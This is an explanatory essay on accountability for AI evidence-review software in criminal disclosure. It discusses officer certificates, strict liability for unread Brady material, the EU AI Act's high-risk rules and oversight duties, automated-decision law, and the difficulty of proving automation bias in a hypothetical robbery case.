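Fisher's Recommendation 24 would make responsibility more visible in each Crown Court case. An officer would certify the steps taken to configure any advanced technology correctly and operate it competently. Fisher suggested a chief technology officer or an accredited senior disclosure officer for this role. The certificate would form part of the Disclosure Management Document, so the defence would see it. Fisher thought that prosecutors who wanted to use AI should be willing to do so transparently.

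The government accepted other parts of the recommendation in principle, but it preferred organisation-wide assurance to the certificate after hearing concerns from what the Home Office calls "operational partners". It did not explain the concerns. An officer might reasonably refuse to vouch for software whose inner workings only the vendor understands, and whoever signed could easily take the blame for failures they had little control over. Eddison-Cook objects that without the certificate, the defence would no longer have a named officer's assurance about the tool used in its case.

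The two approaches would catch different mistakes. The Serious Fraud Office's old software failed to unpack some zipped folders and email archives, which affected about 20 cases. A technician could have found the fault by testing the software on a sample archive, while 20 officers might each have signed a certificate in good faith without noticing it. But a test of the whole system would not have found the boiler message, because the software did what the analyst had asked. Only somebody who looked at the instruction in that case could have noticed that it was too narrow.

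The organisation should therefore vouch for the tool, and a named person should describe how the team used it. The analyst could sign a statement that he had asked for messages about the robbery and the cash, that officers had read the top 4,000 and that nobody had searched for evidence supporting an alibi. He could honestly sign this without understanding the vendor's code. The statement would also make it harder for the prosecutor to plead ignorance, since she would know that nobody had searched for alibi evidence.

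In the United States, signing can also affect immunity. In *Kalina v. Fletcher* (1997), a prosecutor had personally sworn to inaccurate facts to obtain an arrest warrant. The Supreme Court held that she did not have absolute immunity, because any witness could have sworn to those facts. A prosecutor who swears to a statement about a search might lose absolute immunity for the same reason. That risk would encourage care, but prosecutors would probably have someone more junior sign.

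Buying software nationally could strengthen organisation-wide assurance. The Home Office plans for a new National Police Service to buy technology once for all forces. A buyer that large could insist on test results, detailed logs and prompt warnings about known faults, which a small force might not get. But a fault that nobody found before purchase would affect the whole country, and each force might assume somebody else had tested the tool.

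Besides a technical expert shared by both sides, Eddison-Cook considers two other sources of outside assurance. A statutory regulator like the one for forensic science would be independent, but could be slow to set up and might end up checking only that procedures were followed. Private specialists could start sooner, but the firms that know most about review software may also sell it to the agencies they would assess.

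### Should unread evidence count as suppressed?

Hartline and colleagues propose a simpler rule for the United States. They would treat any *Brady* material in the prosecution team's control as suppressed if the team did not disclose it, even if nobody knew or had reason to suspect it existed. Courts have not settled this point. Under their rule, the convicted man would still have to show that the message was material, but he would not have to show that anybody had been careless.

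Their main argument for strict liability concerns incentives. If courts excuse prosecutors for evidence they did not know about, a prosecutor's office gains little by looking for it and may even benefit from a search that avoids it. Under strict liability, the office would have a reason to configure its software well and run a second search for the defence. Judges would not have to decide which classifier or cut-off was reasonable, a ruling that could soon be out of date. The prosecution also usually controls the data and the software, so it can often prevent the mistake more cheaply than the defence can.

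Strict liability gives an office only a limited incentive to search thoroughly, because the office suffers only when somebody discovers its mistake. Suppose a second search takes 20 hours and, in one case in ten, finds evidence that would overturn the conviction if it emerged later. A retrial takes the office 500 hours. If every mistake came to light, skipping the second search would add an average of 50 hours of work per case, so the search would be worth doing. If only 5% came to light, skipping it would add an average of 2.5 hours, and an office that cared only about its workload would skip it. Strict liability would work much better alongside independent checks that made discovery more likely.

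Prosecutors would object that the rule makes them responsible for every file on every device they seize. Hartline and colleagues reply that software has made searching easier. This is true on average, but they acknowledge that software can reduce the total cost of a review while making each additional piece of *Brady* material more expensive to find. In their simulations, some evidence was scattered and took a lot of reading to find. Prosecutors might also respond to the rule by deleting data sooner, or by giving the defence everything, which could overwhelm a small legal team and expose other people's private messages.

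The rule is also less unfair to blameless prosecutors than it may seem, because the usual consequence would be a new trial, not a personal penalty. In *Brady* itself, the Supreme Court said the purpose was "avoidance of an unfair trial to the accused", not punishment for a prosecutor's misdeeds. A retrial can still be painful for a victim who has to give evidence again, and some witnesses may no longer be available. The materiality test limits this harm by ruling out retrials over evidence that would probably have made no difference.

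A rule based on negligence could work if courts made clear that searching only for evidence of guilt was unreasonable. It would be more lenient towards an office that had searched carefully and still missed something. But the convicted man would then have to find out how the office had searched, and he could remain in prison because its method had been reasonable. It is better to use strict liability to decide whether he gets a new trial and to consider fault when deciding whether an officer loses her job. English law already comes close to this separation, because the Court of Appeal decides whether a conviction is safe without having to find anybody at fault.

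### What does the EU's AI Act require?

The AI Act sets duties before anything goes wrong, and divides them between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Its strictest duties cover high-risk systems. Annex III to the Act lists the uses that can make a system high-risk, and two of them could matter here:

- Point 6 includes tools with which law enforcement authorities "evaluate the reliability of evidence" while investigating or prosecuting crimes.
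- Point 8 includes tools that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts.

A tool that ranks messages by relevance probably does not evaluate their reliability. The software ranked the boiler message 31,000th because the words seemed unconnected to a robbery, not because the neighbour seemed dishonest. A program that flagged likely forgeries, or checked two witness statements for contradictions, would fit point 6 much better. It could be argued that ranking should also count, because legislators wanted to protect the right to a fair trial and an unread alibi can harm a defendant as much as one the software labels unreliable. That is a good reason to change the Act, but applying point 6 to ranking now would stretch its wording.

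Point 8 may cover the same software when a judge uses it. A French investigating judge who asked a tool to find the important messages in a case would be using it to research facts. The software could therefore be high-risk when she used it but not when the police did, even if it ranked the messages identically. A police tool could also be high-risk under another part of point 6 if it profiled people, for example by predicting which of a suspect's contacts were likely to be criminals.

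Article 6(3) exempts a listed use from the high-risk rules if the system poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. A system can qualify, for example, by performing only a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed areas. The Act's introductory text gives "indexing, searching, text and speech processing" in file-handling software as examples, so a vendor could argue that ranking is a form of searching. That argument is convincing when the software indexes all 40,000 messages and officers choose what to look for, but much less so when the ranking determines which 36,000 nobody reads, because the exemption is for systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

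Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, and no authority checks the decision before they sell the system. Laux and Ruschemeier call this a gap in protection, since people may rely so heavily on a tool meant to support their decisions that it effectively makes them. When software ranks evidence, the gap exists even without automation bias, because a sceptical officer may still never open an important message.

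If the tool is high-risk, Article 14 requires the provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the robbery case, the vendor would be responsible if the screen was misleading, and the police force would be responsible if its disclosure officer had no authority to read past the cut-off.

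Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias. Only the provider has an explicit duty concerning awareness of the bias, but the deployer controls workload, training and deadlines. They argue that Article 26 should be read as giving deployers a similar duty. They also worry that providers will treat their duty as a requirement to print a warning, although the Act requires effective oversight.

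Under Article 25, a police force takes on the provider's duties itself if it changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. Using a general chatbot to judge whether witnesses are telling the truth could have this effect. Companies that break the main high-risk rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state sets its own rules on fining public authorities, so a police force might pay nothing.

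None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed them. The duties for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027.

### When is a decision fully automated?

An older EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, governs how police and prosecutors handle personal data. Article 11 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. National law can permit such decisions, but only with safeguards that include at least the right to have a person intervene.

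The man in the robbery case could argue that software alone had decided that nobody would read his alibi. The state would reply that an analyst had set the cut-off and a prosecutor had decided to charge him. A 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about the credit agency SCHUFA helps him a little. Under a similar rule in the General Data Protection Regulation, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision may count as automated even if the organisations involved have followed the AI Act's rules on human oversight.

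But a lender who refuses a loan because of a low score is acting on that score, while the prosecutor charged the man because of other evidence and did not know about the message, so Article 11 probably would not help him. It would apply more naturally if software recommended charges and a prosecutor approved them without looking at the evidence. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement".

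### Could anyone prove that automation bias caused the mistake?

A court would struggle to establish that automation bias caused a particular failure. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that psychologists usually identify the bias in experiments with many decisions, and a single decision is rarely enough. Recreating the officer's working conditions and testing people in them would be slow and expensive. There is no standard test for the bias, and even the well-known test for unconscious social bias is controversial as a predictor of behaviour.

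They expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses who examine the records. If the log showed that the disclosure officer had marked 4,000 messages in one seven-hour shift, an expert could work out that she had spent about six seconds on each. This would be evidence that she was working too quickly to read carefully, but it would not show that she trusted the software too much, because she might have worked just as fast if the messages had been in date order.

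The correct decision is also hard to establish afterwards. Laux and Ruschemeier note that bias is difficult to measure without a known right answer, and that legal proceedings have no outside standard for determining one. The boiler message is an easier case than most because it obviously supported the alibi. If a message only hinted at another suspect, two careful officers might disagree about whether it met the disclosure test, and the one who agreed with the software would not necessarily be biased.

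Even clear proof that the officer had trusted the ranking too much would not prove that her trust caused the mistake. If she had ignored the ranking and read 4,000 messages at random, she would still have had a 90% chance of missing the right one. But a search of all the messages sent around the time of the robbery would certainly have included it, so the argument that her trust caused the mistake is much stronger if that search is the comparison.

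The man's lawyers would therefore do better to challenge the instruction and the cut-off than the officer's state of mind. They would need the search log to show who chose them, and the message's time stamp to show that a simple search by date would have found the message.
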